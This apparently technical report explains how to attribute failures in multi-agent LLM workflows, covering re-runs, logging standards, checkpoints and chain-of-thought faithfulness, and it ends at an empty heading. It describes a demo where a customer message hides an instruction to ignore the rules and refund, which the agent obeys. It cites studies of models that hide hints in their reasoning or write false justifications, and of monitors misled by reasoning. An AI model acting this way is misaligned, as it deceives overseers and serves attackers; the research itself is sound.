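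In one inconclusive case, the agents had to find a paper linked at the bottom of a news article. The edit was an instruction for the browsing agent to jump straight to the bottom of the page. The agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one screen instead, so the re-runs never tested the diagnosis. Ma and colleagues then gave the agent a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved its handling of PDF files. With these changes, DoVer's edits solved this task and two others that had been inconclusive. The high inconclusive rates on the Who&When tasks therefore partly reflect the agents' limited abilities, and are weak evidence about whether the diagnoses were right.

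### Why one successful re-run proves little

A workflow that failed once may succeed the next time without any correction. To find out whether a correction helped, the engineer also needs control runs, which start from the same point but keep the original output.

Suppose the workflow succeeds in 7 of 10 re-runs with the corrected output and in 4 of 10 with the original one. The difference in success rates is 0.3. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance if the engineer repeated the experiment, is

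√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/10 + 0.4 × 0.6/10) ≈ 0.21

where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without the correction, and n is the number of runs in each group. A range of two standard errors on either side runs from about −0.12 to 0.72, so the correction may have done nothing. With 100 runs in each group and the same success rates, the standard error falls to about 0.07 and the range narrows to between 0.17 and 0.43. Twenty runs in each group would be just enough to make a difference of 0.3 equal to two standard errors. A smaller improvement, from 0.4 to 0.5, would require about 200.

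Ma and colleagues report no control runs without an edit. They tried two self-criticism methods on the 26 failed Who&When tasks from GAIA, and all 26 still failed with both. But one method only rewrote the final answer and the other added a single round of work at the end, so these results don't show how often the system would have succeeded if it had restarted midway with its original instructions.

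Without controls, the rule of two successes in three runs is easy to pass by luck. If a task succeeds 40% of the time unaided, the chance of at least two successes in three runs is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35

An edit that did nothing would therefore pass as a validated diagnosis about a third of the time. If DoVer tested one such edit in each of a trace's four attempts, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.648⁴, or 82%.

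How much this matters depends on the tasks. On GSMPlus, the agents solved 91% of the problems on the first run, so many of the 214 failures may have been chance errors that a plain re-run would have fixed. This makes the 49% recovery rate hard to interpret. On GAIA Level 1, the agents solved 42% on the first run. The questions they failed were presumably harder, but nobody measured how often a plain re-run would have solved them.

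The results on the Who&When tasks are more convincing, because the system failed 52 of the 57 on its first run. If each unedited re-run had a 10% chance of success, only 2.8% of useless edits would pass the rule, whereas DoVer validated about 16% of its diagnoses on these tasks. The unaided success rate probably varies between tasks, which would raise the 2.8% somewhat, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

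### Redrawing a step instead of correcting it

To correct a step, someone must decide what the right output would have been. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah avoids this by having the same model produce the step again from the same input. The workflow then continues from the new output, and the engineer repeats this many times to estimate how often the failure recurs. The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the model sees, or switch to a different model from that step onwards.

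Redrawing a step also reruns every later step, which complicates the test. Suppose the reader drops the currency from one invoice in ten, the converter asks about nine in ten missing currencies, and the checker rejects half of all wrong orders. In the actual run, all three failed. The table shows what happens if the engineer redraws one step and lets the rest of the workflow continue.

| Step redrawn | Chance of underpayment | Reduction from the actual run |
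|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Converter | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Checker | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payment tool | 1 | 0 |

Redrawing the reader's step has the largest effect, partly because the converter and the checker then run again too. If another model had sorted the mail before the reader started, redrawing that irrelevant step would also reduce the chance of underpayment by 0.995. The size of the effect alone therefore can't identify the cause.

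Shah chooses the "point of commitment", the last step where redrawing has a measurable effect, meaning that the effect's confidence interval excludes zero. In the invoice case this is the checker's approval, because redrawing the payment tool's step changes nothing. The rule closely resembles Chen and colleagues' point where failure becomes inevitable, and it too can fail to identify a reader that drops every currency as the cause.

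The step the rule selects can also depend on the number of re-runs. If a model sent the payments and queried one suspicious order in a hundred, 20 re-runs would probably miss the effect and the rule would select the checker, but a thousand would probably detect it and the rule would select the payment step.

Redrawing also provides the control runs that DoVer lacks. Restarting from the converter leaves the reader's "12,000" in place, so these runs are the right comparison for a test of the reader. In this example, 95% of them would end in the right payment. An engineer who corrected the reader's output and stopped after one success would therefore credit the correction with a result that was very likely without it.

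Some failures require several steps to go wrong together. For these, Shah estimates each step's Shapley value by keeping some steps at their actual outputs, sampling new outputs for the others, and averaging over random orders of the steps.

Shah tested both methods on small artificial workflows in which the right answer was known. In a three-step workflow where the middle step decided the outcome, the point-of-commitment rule correctly identified that step. Another workflow failed only if the first two steps both went wrong. Redrawing everything reduced the chance of failure by 0.91, which implies that each of those steps went wrong 30% of the time (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). Each should therefore have received 0.455, and the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for the third step. Redrawing one step at a time should give effects of 0.91 for the first step and 0.7 for the second, which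 add up to far more than the total reduction of 0.91.

In a more realistic demonstration, which used imitation tools, a customer's message to a support agent contained a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looked up the order, decided on a refund, issued it and wrote a confirmation. The software identified the decision as the cause, although the next step paid out the money. Shah didn't test the software on Who&When or any other collection of natural failures, so its accuracy on long, messy traces is unknown. Long traces would also require a lot of computation, since redrawing each step of a 50-step run 100 times takes 5,000 partial runs.

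### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Tests need more runs because a workflow doesn't always do the same thing from the same starting point. The most obvious reason is sampling, the random choice among likely tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a difference of one token can lead to a different tool call, which changes everything after it. An engineer with full control of the model can remove this source of variation by reusing a saved state of the random-number generator. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero also works in principle, because the model then always picks the most likely token.

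Hosted models can give different answers even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can affect a sum. For example, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost when added to 10²⁰.

A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects how its chips split up long sums. The rounding errors in those sums therefore depend on how busy the server is. They are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and type of chips also matter, and the problem is worst in models that reason at length, because an early difference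 can change the rest of the reasoning.

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to rewrite the affected routines so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. This is called batch invariance, and it makes the model slower. mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a commentary that quotes the lab's measurements, reports that a test workload took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after one routine was improved. The improved version took about 60% longer than the standard one.

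SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running open models, now offer the option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's implementation, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists the models on which its implementation has been checked. A company that rents a model through a commercial service usually can't change these routines.

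Such a company also can't stop the provider from changing the model or the way it runs. The blog zansara notes that OpenAI lets users set a random seed but promises only to try to repeat an output. OpenAI also returns a code, the system fingerprint, that shows when the configuration has changed. The engineer can then tell that a re-run may not be comparable with the original, but can't use the code to restore the old configuration.

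Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble when they tried to repeat software-engineering studies that used OpenAI's models. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, they report that five of the studies could still be run and that they could not fully reproduce any of the five. Changes to the models are one of several possible reasons.

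### The noise from rebuilding a model's state

To restart a model partway through its output, engineers usually send it the earlier text again as a new prompt. This leaves the model in a slightly different internal state. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache. When it receives the same text as a prompt, it recomputes these results in larger blocks, with slightly different rounding.

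Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on three small models solving maths problems. The experiment looked at points where the model had nearly chosen a different token. At each point, Matteson ran several continuations with the original token and several with the runner-up. The credit for the original token was

share of correct answers with the original token − share of correct answers with the runner-up

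Matteson estimated this credit twice from the stored state and once after sending the text again, using the same random seeds each time. The difference between the first two estimates shows how much the result varies even when the state is restored properly.

In the main experiment, the two estimates from the stored state disagreed about whether the credit was positive, negative or zero in 15.1% of cases. A third estimate, made by sending the model the text again, disagreed with the first in 33.8% of cases. Both percentages exclude points where every estimate was zero. Across six setups, sending the text again added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement. With batch-invariant routines, all three estimates were identical at all 395 points tested.

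Most of the disagreements were between zero and a small positive or negative credit. With only four continuations for each token, one changed answer can move the credit from 0 to 0.25. The credit changed sign in at most 6.2% of cases. The errors also roughly cancelled out, so the noise has little effect on a study that averages over many points.

The choice between using the stored state and sending the text again matters more when the aim is to identify decisive tokens. Matteson listed the tokens with an estimated credit of at least 0.5, positive or negative, and compared the lists from different estimates. When both estimates used the stored state, 84% of the tokens on at least one list were on both, compared with only 68% when one estimate used text sent again.

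The experiment chose cases where tokens were nearly tied, so an error such as a missing euro sign may be much less sensitive to rounding. Matteson also develops software for saving model states, although the paper recommends batch-invariant routines first. An engineer who can use neither can rebuild the state in the same way for the corrected runs and the control runs. Both groups then contain the same kind of noise, which will average out over enough repetitions.

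### Websites, payments and other outside events

A re-run also requires restoring the workflow's environment. Coding agents are the easiest case, because they work in a sandbox that an engineer can copy. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, 2026) used such copies to train a coding agent. They went back to selected steps, had the agent try a different action, and rewarded or penalised the original action according to which run passed the software tests.

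Li and colleagues ran the correct solution to each task three times, with different random seeds and the tests in a different order, and dropped the task if the results differed. This removed 6.8% of the tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another. Common causes were tests that depended on the time zone or on the order in which a program happened to list items. The researchers also kept frozen copies of the software packages that the tasks install, and recorded web requests so that they could replay the responses.

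In one example from Li and colleagues, an agent repaired a program but made a typo in an error message, and the tests failed. A second run from the same point used a slightly different edit with the right message, and the tests passed. Li and colleagues warn that a single pair of runs does not establish what one action contributed, even when the cause looks as clear as this typo, because the later steps also varied. Thousands of such comparisons were still useful for training. After equal training time on the same hardware, an agent trained with them solved 41.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, compared with 36.7% for an agent trained only on final results.

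Live websites are harder to restore. A page may have changed or disappeared since the original run, so a re-run can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the correction. Recorded pages solve this only if the agent requests the same ones, and a corrected agent may well request a page that wasn't recorded because the original agent never visited it. Li and colleagues excluded tasks in which a request did not match the recordings, but an engineer who needs to explain one important failure can't exclude it.

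Re-running the workflow must not repeat payments, emails or orders. The engineer has to replace the payment tool with an imitation that records the payment without sending money. The imitation also has to have the same faults as the real tool. If the real tool had the outdated limit of $12,000 and the imitation did not, correcting the reader would appear to solve the problem, but the real tool would still underpay the supplier.

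### Repairs that work for other reasons

Even a well-controlled experiment shows only that an edit improved the outcome, and the edit may have worked around the original error without removing it. In one of *DoVer*'s validated diagnoses, the browsing agent kept scrolling through NASA's archive of astronomy pictures and missed the right entry. The edit instructed it to search by date and keyword instead, and the system found the answer. This shows that a better search strategy would have rescued the run, but not that the scrolling mistakes caused the failure, because the edit replaced the original plan instead of correcting those mistakes within it.

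The model that writes DoVer's edits is also given the correct answer to the task. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the answer, but its edits can still steer the agents in a direction they would not have found themselves. Control runs without any edit would not reveal whether this help made the difference. A stricter comparison would add an equally detailed hint at a step that nobody suspects. If those runs succeeded just as often, success after editing the suspected step would be poor evidence that the step caused the failure.

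Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same failed run. This is expected when a failure has several but-for causes, as in the original invoice workflow.

An unsuccessful repair can also mislead. In the variant with two readers, correcting only one of them changes nothing, so each diagnosis would probably count as refuted under DoVer's rule. Only a re-run that corrects both readers would reveal the cause. An engineer with ten suspected steps would have 45 such pairs to test.

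## What a log must contain to support attribution

An engineer can read or re-run only what the workflow recorded. To measure how much the record matters, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 220 failed runs in TraceElephant and asked it to find the agent and step that caused each failure, first with the complete record and then with parts of it removed. GPT-4o worked as an agent that could list every step's output and open any step to read its full input. It also had the correct answer to each task.

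| Record available to the judge | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The system description covers the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the workflow's design and code. An agent's input is everything it received before it acted, including earlier messages.

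The paper reports that a complete record raises step accuracy by 76%. This is the relative gain from 17% to 30%. The absolute gain is 13 percentage points, or about 29 of the 220 runs. Removing only the inputs lowered accuracy by 11 points, and removing only the description lowered it by 7. Removing both lowered it by 13 points, less than the combined 18. The two probably overlap, because an agent's standing instructions appear in both.

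The low scores without inputs are similar to earlier results. GPT-4o found the right step in 16% of the runs when it was given only the outputs, all at once. It had scored 12.5% to 13.5% on Who&When, whose logs also contain only outputs. These scores fit Chen and colleagues' estimate that outputs alone leave at least 21% of the Who&When failures ambiguous.

The size of the gain may depend on how the decisive step is defined. A judge needs to know the agents' jobs to apply TraceElephant's rule, so the description of the system might matter less under a rule that picks the earliest error. Even with a complete record, the judge still missed the labelled step in 70% of the runs.

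Chen and colleagues then added a copy of the workflow that the judge could re-run. The judge proposed up to three suspected steps, changed the input at each one to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checked the next three steps for an improvement. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain was six runs out of 220, two in each of the three systems tested, so chance could explain it. The test was also limited, because three steps can show better behaviour but usually can't show whether the whole run would have succeeded.

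### What to record

The fields a log needs follow from the questions an analyst will ask about each step.

| Question | What to record | What the answer helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent or tool, the step number and the time | Which component produced an output |
| What exactly did it receive? | The full text and files, including instructions and earlier messages | Whether it could have done better |
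| What did it return? | The full output, including tool calls and their results | Whether the output contained an error |
| Which earlier outputs did it use? | The step that produced each part of the input | Where a wrong input came from |
| Which model version, prompt, settings and tools did it run with? | The exact version, standing instructions, sampling settings and tool list | Whether a later test uses the same component |
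| What state would a re-run have to restore? | Files, databases, agents' memories and the position in the stream of random numbers | Whether a re-run starts from the same point |

A log must record the text that reached the model, which may differ from the document it came from. Suppose ordinary software converts each invoice to text before passing it to the model, and loses the euro sign. The model then receives "12,000" and copies it correctly. If the log contained only the original invoice, the missing euro sign would look like the model's error.

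Chen and colleagues recorded exact inputs without changing the agents' code by having each workflow send its model requests through a proxy, a program that copied each request and response while passing them between the workflow and the model. Such a proxy records tool calls only when they appear in messages to or from a model. In the invoice workflow, it would not record the payment itself, so the payment tool would need its own log.

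A log should record the input itself, because a summary may omit details needed for attribution. The TraceElephant paper gives an example, evidently shortened, in which agents plan a trip to Disney World. The planner's recorded input is "Theme parks and ticket options have been retrieved." This doesn't show whether the planner had seen the ticket rules before it drafted the plan.

A log must also use a consistent definition of a step. Magentic-One's runs in Who&When average about 29 model calls by Chen and colleagues' count, but they have far more steps because the logs record each decision about which agent should act next as several steps. CaptainAgent's logs omit these decisions, so if one caused a failure, an analyst would have no step to attribute it to.

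### The log of the invoice run

A complete log of the invoice run might look like this:

| Step | Component | Exact input | Source of the input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader | "Extract the amount due." Invoice: "Total: €12,000" | Invoice | "12,000" |
| 2 | Converter | "Convert to dollars. Ask if anything is missing." "12,000" | Step 1 | "$12,000" |
| 3 | Checker | "Approve the payment if it matches the invoice." Invoice: "Total: €12,000". Proposed payment: "$12,000" | Invoice, step 2 | "Approved" |
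| 4 | Payment tool | Approved order for $12,000 | Steps 2 and 3 | $12,000 sent |

The log would also give each model's version, settings and tools, and point to a saved copy of the workflow's state.

Without the column of exact inputs, the log contains only "12,000", "$12,000", "Approved" and a payment of $12,000. A correct run for a $12,000 invoice would leave the same record, so an engineer could not tell that the currency had been dropped. If the converter's input were the only one logged, the engineer could see that the amount had no currency at step 2, but not whether the invoice had included one. If only the checker's input were missing, the engineer could trace the omission to the reader but might rule out the checker as a cause, assuming it never received the invoice.

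A failure can be the fault of the instructions rather than of any model. Suppose the model reading the invoice was told, "Return the amount as a plain number." The model then did what the developer asked, and the instruction needs fixing. A log that recorded the invoice and the answer but not the instruction would suggest that the model made the mistake.

### Who called whom, and whose data they used

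A call tree shows which component started which. Data lineage shows whose output went into whose input. The two often match, but they differ when agents share a memory or a file.

Suppose the company adds a notes agent, which reads suppliers' emails every night and updates a shared file of facts about them. One night it wrongly writes that this supplier bills in dollars. The next day, the converter receives "12,000" and finds the supplier's currency in the file, so it doesn't ask about it. An orchestrator calls all the components in the invoice run.

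| Component | Called by | Data from |
|---|---|---|
| Notes agent, the night before | Scheduling program | Suppliers' emails |
| Reader | Orchestrator | Invoice |
| Converter | Orchestrator | Reader, notes file |
| Checker | Orchestrator | Invoice, converter |
| Payment tool | Orchestrator | Converter, checker |

An engineer who followed the calls upwards from the converter would reach the orchestrator, which made no error. The notes agent is not in this call tree, because it ran the night before as part of a different trace. The tree also doesn't show that the converter's figure came from the reader, since the orchestrator called both.

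By the time someone investigates, the notes agent may have corrected the file, so the log has to identify the version the converter read. One way is to record a hash of the file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the contents change, and to keep the old versions.

Lineage shows only what a step had available. The converter may have ignored the false note and guessed, as it did in the original case, and the engineer would need re-runs without the note to find out. Lineage also helps little when every agent reads the whole conversation, because step 50 then has all 49 earlier steps in its lineage and the search is no narrower than before.

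### OpenTelemetry's traces

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, which represents one operation, such as a model call. According to OpenTelemetry's *Overview*, a span contains a name, start and finish times, attributes (named values, such as which model was used) and the identifier of its parent, the span for the operation that started it. The spans of one run also share a trace identifier, so monitoring software can collect them from different computers and assemble them into a call tree.

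In an example from Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a "Research Agent" searches documents, summarises them and calls a tool named "transfer_to_writer". The spans of a "Writer Agent" appear below that tool call. The span tree shows that the writer ran because of the transfer, but its structure does not show which findings the writer received.

Spans can also record some lineage. In OpenTelemetry, a span can link to causally related spans, including those in other traces. The converter's span could therefore link to the span in which the notes agent wrote the file. A developer would have to add support for this, because an ordinary file does not carry the identifier of the span that wrote it, whereas a component receives its parent's identifier from the call that starts it.

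OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are meant to have different products record the details of a model call under the same names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has fields for the temperature, the random seed, the requested model and the model that responded. The last two can differ, as when a request for "gpt-4" goes to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". The recorded provider can be wrong, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name, identifier and version.

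The conventions also have fields for instructions, inputs, outputs, and the arguments and results of tool calls, but software should leave these empty unless a developer opts in. OpenTelemetry's reasons are storage costs, privacy rules and the need for separate access controls. *Inside the LLM Call*, OpenTelemetry's walkthrough of the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, shows that the default data is mainly model names, token counts and durations. A default log of the invoice run would therefore record four completed operations but omit the text "12,000", so it would contain less than the Who&When logs do.

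Turning on the content fields may take only one setting and is probably the most useful change a developer can make for attribution. The log will still be incomplete, because the list of available tools is a separate option, lineage through shared files depends on links, and a span doesn't save the state needed to restart the workflow.

A log should also state which version of the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions it follows, because the field names may change and a search for a new name will miss older records. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. According to Holloran (2026) in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, everything in the repository still had the status "Development" on 4 December.

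### Provenance and PROV-AGENT

Provenance standards start from the data instead of the calls. The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a general format for recording where a piece of data came from. Its three basic elements are entities, such as files; activities, which are processes that use or produce entities; and agents, which can be people, organisations or software. An agent, as quoted in the documentation of the Python library prov, is "something that bears some form of responsibility" for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

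Named relations connect these elements. Part of the record for the invoice run would be:

- reading *used* the invoice
- "12,000" *wasGeneratedBy* reading
- conversion *used* "12,000"
- conversion *used* the notes file
- "$12,000" *wasGeneratedBy* conversion

An engineer can follow these relations back from the wrong payment to the notes file and then to the notes agent, even though no call connects the two runs. But PROV is a general standard that predates language-model agents and has no specific elements for prompts, model versions or sampling settings.

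*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that records each model call as an activity that uses a prompt and a model and produces a response. The entry for the model holds its name, provider and settings such as temperature. If an agent's tool relies on a model's response, another relation links the tool's run to the model call. Developers mark each tool they want to record with one line of code, and wrap the model in software that saves every prompt and response.

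Souza and colleagues developed the format with a workflow for 3D-printing metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in mind. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible control decisions, another program scores them, and an agent that uses GPT-4o picks one. The agent also considers its previous decision, so an error can affect every later layer. If the choice for layer 2 looks odd, an engineer can follow the record back to the prompt and response behind it. Once the cause is known, the engineer can also follow the record forwards from the faulty decision to find which other results depended on it and need checking.

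The forward and backward searches find possible causes and effects. In a print with a thousand layers, the last decision has all 999 earlier ones in its lineage, and the record alone doesn't show which of them mattered. Souza and colleagues demonstrated their queries on an imitation of the printing workflow, which was still under development. They did not measure how often the queries found the true source of an error. Their first version records only an agent's name and identifier, although the format can also store model and tool versions.

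| What the log needs | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | PROV | PROV-AGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact inputs and outputs | Only if a developer opts in | As general data | Yes, including prompts and responses |
| Sources of each input | Only through added links | Yes | Yes |
| Model version and settings | Yes, where available | No specific fields | Yes, where available |
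| A saved state for re-runs | No | No | No |

A company that already uses OpenTelemetry could combine the two approaches by storing each span's identifier in its provenance record. It could then trace the wrong payment to the data behind it, and that data to the model call that produced it.

### Checkpoints

To re-run a workflow from the middle, an engineer needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything that the remaining steps can read or that affects how they run. This includes the agents' conversations and memories, the files and databases they use, the orchestrator's list of unfinished tasks, and counters such as the number of retries left. It also includes the position in the random number stream. Without it, most of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored copies diverged from the original run.

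Saving all this after every step can take a lot of time and storage, especially if the agents work on a large database. The workflow can instead save it only occasionally, and an engineer can rebuild the states in between. To reach the point before step 30, for example, the engineer restores the checkpoint from step 20 and feeds the recorded model outputs and tool results into the workflow's ordinary software, without calling the models or tools again. At step 30 the engineer inserts the corrected output, and from then on the models run normally.

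Replaying a run from its log works only if the ordinary software behaves as it did the first time. The engineer has to run the same version of the code and supply any clock values from the log. The engineer also has to repeat any changes a tool made, because the tool's recorded result doesn't recreate them. If step 25 edited a file, the same edit has to be made in the restored copy, or step 30 will read the old text.

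A company cannot use a checkpoint to restore a rented model after its provider withdraws it. With an open model, the company can keep a copy and recompute the model's internal activity for any logged input, so the log does not need to store that activity.

### Storage and sampling

Logging inputs in full takes much more space than logging outputs, because each model call usually repeats the conversation so far. Suppose that a run has 50 steps, each step writes 500 tokens, and every agent receives everything written before it. The outputs come to 50 × 500 = 25,000 tokens. The inputs come to

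500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 612,500 tokens

or about 25 times as much. Most of this is repetition. A log can store each message once and, for each input, list the identifiers of the messages it contained. The 612,500 tokens then shrink to 1,225 identifiers, which also show whose outputs each agent received. If an agent summarises the conversation to save space, the log has to treat the summary as a step with its own input and output, or the lineage will break there.

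A fuller record can also be harder for a judge model to use. On the complete TraceElephant traces, GPT-4o found the right step in 28.1% of runs when it read everything at once and in 16.7% when it went step by step. On Who&When, going step by step worked better. Chen and colleagues suspect that the inputs grew longer than the model could use well. The agent that opened individual steps as needed did slightly better than both methods, so it helps if the log lets a reader retrieve one step at a time.

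Companies can also save space by sampling, which means keeping only some of the traces. Dash0, a company that sells monitoring software, describes two methods. In head-based sampling, the system decides at the start of a run whether to keep the trace, and all later steps follow that decision. In tail-based sampling, it holds the spans until the run is over and then decides. A system that decided about each span separately would leave incomplete traces. If it kept 90% of spans at random, the chance of keeping every step of a 50-step run would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

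Head-based sampling is good enough for estimating how often each component fails, but a company that keeps a tenth of its runs will lose the record of about nine failures in ten. Tail-based sampling can keep every failed run, as long as the system can recognise the failure. The invoice run ended with four completed steps and no error message, so a rule that kept only runs with errors would discard it. This company would do better to keep every run that sent money, at least until suppliers have had time to complain. That may take a long time, since the incidents that Wu documented went unnoticed for up to 60 days.

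Shortening the record of each run has risks too. OpenTelemetry lets software shorten long messages, which could remove the line with the euro sign. Deleting the oldest steps first would be worse. In TraceElephant, the decisive steps of Magentic-One and the coding system SWE-Agent were concentrated near the beginning of the runs. Early errors are also the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the judge identified the decisive step 52% of the time when it fell in the last third of the run and 8% of the time when it fell in the first third.

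### Private data

Prompts often contain names, account numbers and other private details. Holloran notes that a monitoring company probably controls access to them less strictly than the customer does in its own database. For workflows in daily use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the contents separately and putting only a reference in the span, so that most engineers can see the call tree but only a few can read the contents. It also advises software that uses such storage to upload the contents of every run, including runs whose spans the sampler discards. The customer can then keep only a small sample of its spans and still have the evidence for a later investigation.

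The same document did not define a common way to record the references, and listed this as future work. Until one exists, a company that changes its monitoring software may have to convert its references or lose the connection between its traces and their contents.

Redacting private details before storage can also remove the evidence of an error. If a filter replaces every sum of money with "[AMOUNT]", the invoice, the reader's output and the converter's output all contain the same label, and an engineer can't see that the reader dropped the currency. A filter that replaced only the digits would leave "€[NUMBER]" in the invoice and "[NUMBER]" in the reader's output, which is enough to find the omission. Names need consistent labels, so that "Supplier A" always stands for the same company and an engineer can still notice that an agent confused two suppliers.

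Chen and colleagues suggest hashing as another way to hide sensitive text. The hashes of "12,000 euros" and "12,000" differ, so an engineer could see that something changed between the invoice amount and the reader's output, but not what the change was. A plain hash does not protect short values well, because anyone can compute the hashes of all likely amounts and look for a match. Including a secret key in the computation prevents this.

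TraceElephant avoided most of the problem. Its tasks came from public benchmarks, and its browser had no personal history. An automatic filter removed file paths and possible personal identifiers, and then someone inspected every trace before release. A company can't inspect every trace of its daily traffic, so it has to rely more on access controls and on deleting contents after a fixed time.

### Logs that reveal tampering

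An attribution is only as trustworthy as the log behind it, which matters most when several companies share a workflow or the law requires a log. An agent with access to its own log could also overwrite it by accident. The simplest protection is to have a program outside the agents write the log, as Chen and colleagues' proxy does, and to store the log where the agents cannot change it.

A tamper-evident log goes further and makes later changes visible. With each record rᵢ, the system stores a hash

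hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where H is the function that computes the hash and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous record. If someone later changes the reader's output in step 1 from "12,000" to "12,000 euros", h₁ no longer matches the record. Anyone who recomputes h₁ to hide the change must also recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄. The company that owns the log could do this, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a customer or an auditor, who can compare it with the log later.

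Deleting a record breaks such a chain, so a company that may need to delete private data can put only a keyed hash of each prompt and response in the chain and store the text elsewhere. It can then delete the text and leave the chain intact, although it will no longer be able to show what the text was.

The chain does not protect against records that were false or missing from the start. If the reader's software logs "12,000 euros" but sends "12,000" to the converter, the false record will pass every later check. An engineer can catch this if the converter separately logs what it received, because the output recorded at step 1 will not match the input recorded at step 2.

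## Tracing why a model produced the faulty output

A complete log can show which step failed without showing why the model at that step produced its output. In the invoice run, the log shows that the reader received "Total: €12,000" with the instruction "Extract the amount due" and returned "12,000". The reader may have failed to detect the euro sign, or it may have detected the sign and left it out because the instruction mentioned only an amount.

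The two explanations need different repairs. If the reader registered the sign, adding "include the currency" to its instructions will probably be enough. If it overlooked the sign, the same instruction could make things worse, because a reader that has to name a currency may guess dollars. The engineer could ask the reader which currency the invoice uses, but a correct answer would show only that it can read the sign, not that it did so in the failed run. Better evidence has to come from the text the model wrote before answering, its responses to altered inputs, or its internal computations.

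### What the model wrote before it answered

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reader had written "The total is 12,000 euros, but I only need the number", the engineer would seem to have the explanation. That reasoning explains the answer only if it reflects what drove the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness.

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic study from April 2025 in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where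 it had used the hint, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be accurate about what it includes. They repeated the hint test on three small open models, and in every setting at least 80% of the explanations failed. They then put the failed explanations through two other tests. One replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis and checks whether the answer changes, which would mean the model was relying on the text. The other trains the model to forget a single reasoning step and checks the answer again. In some models, more than half of the failed explanations passed at least one of these tests. This gives an engineer only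 limited reassurance, since reasoning can influence an answer and still omit the factor the engineer is looking for.

Their next experiment suggests something an engineer could try, which is to sample the reasoning many times. If n samples all gave the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k samples mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. Suppose the engineer repeats the reader's step until it has dropped the currency ten times, and two of the ten explanations mention the euro sign. A single explanation then has a 20% chance of mentioning it, but four have a 67% chance of including at least one mention. With the professor's hint, one of Zaman and Srivastava's models reached nearly 90% at 16 samples, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the researchers put the hint in the formatting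 or in a metadata tag, extra samples made little difference. A euro sign is arguably more like a formatting detail than a professor's opinion, so resampling may not help much here. It also produces explanations of new answers, not of the one that caused the failure.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) finds that a model's written reasoning can omit key factors even when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour, and the paper acknowledges that its notion of a "key influential factor" is vague.

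Reading a model's reasoning still helps in many cases. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading it can be far more effective for spotting misbehaviour than looking only at actions and outputs. But a plausible explanation can also mislead a judge model. In a simulated security test that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations in GPT-6 Astra's records when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained why the miss rate rose. An engineer using a judge model could first have it identify a suspect output from the inputs and outputs alone, before showing it the reasoning.

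### Models that write down less

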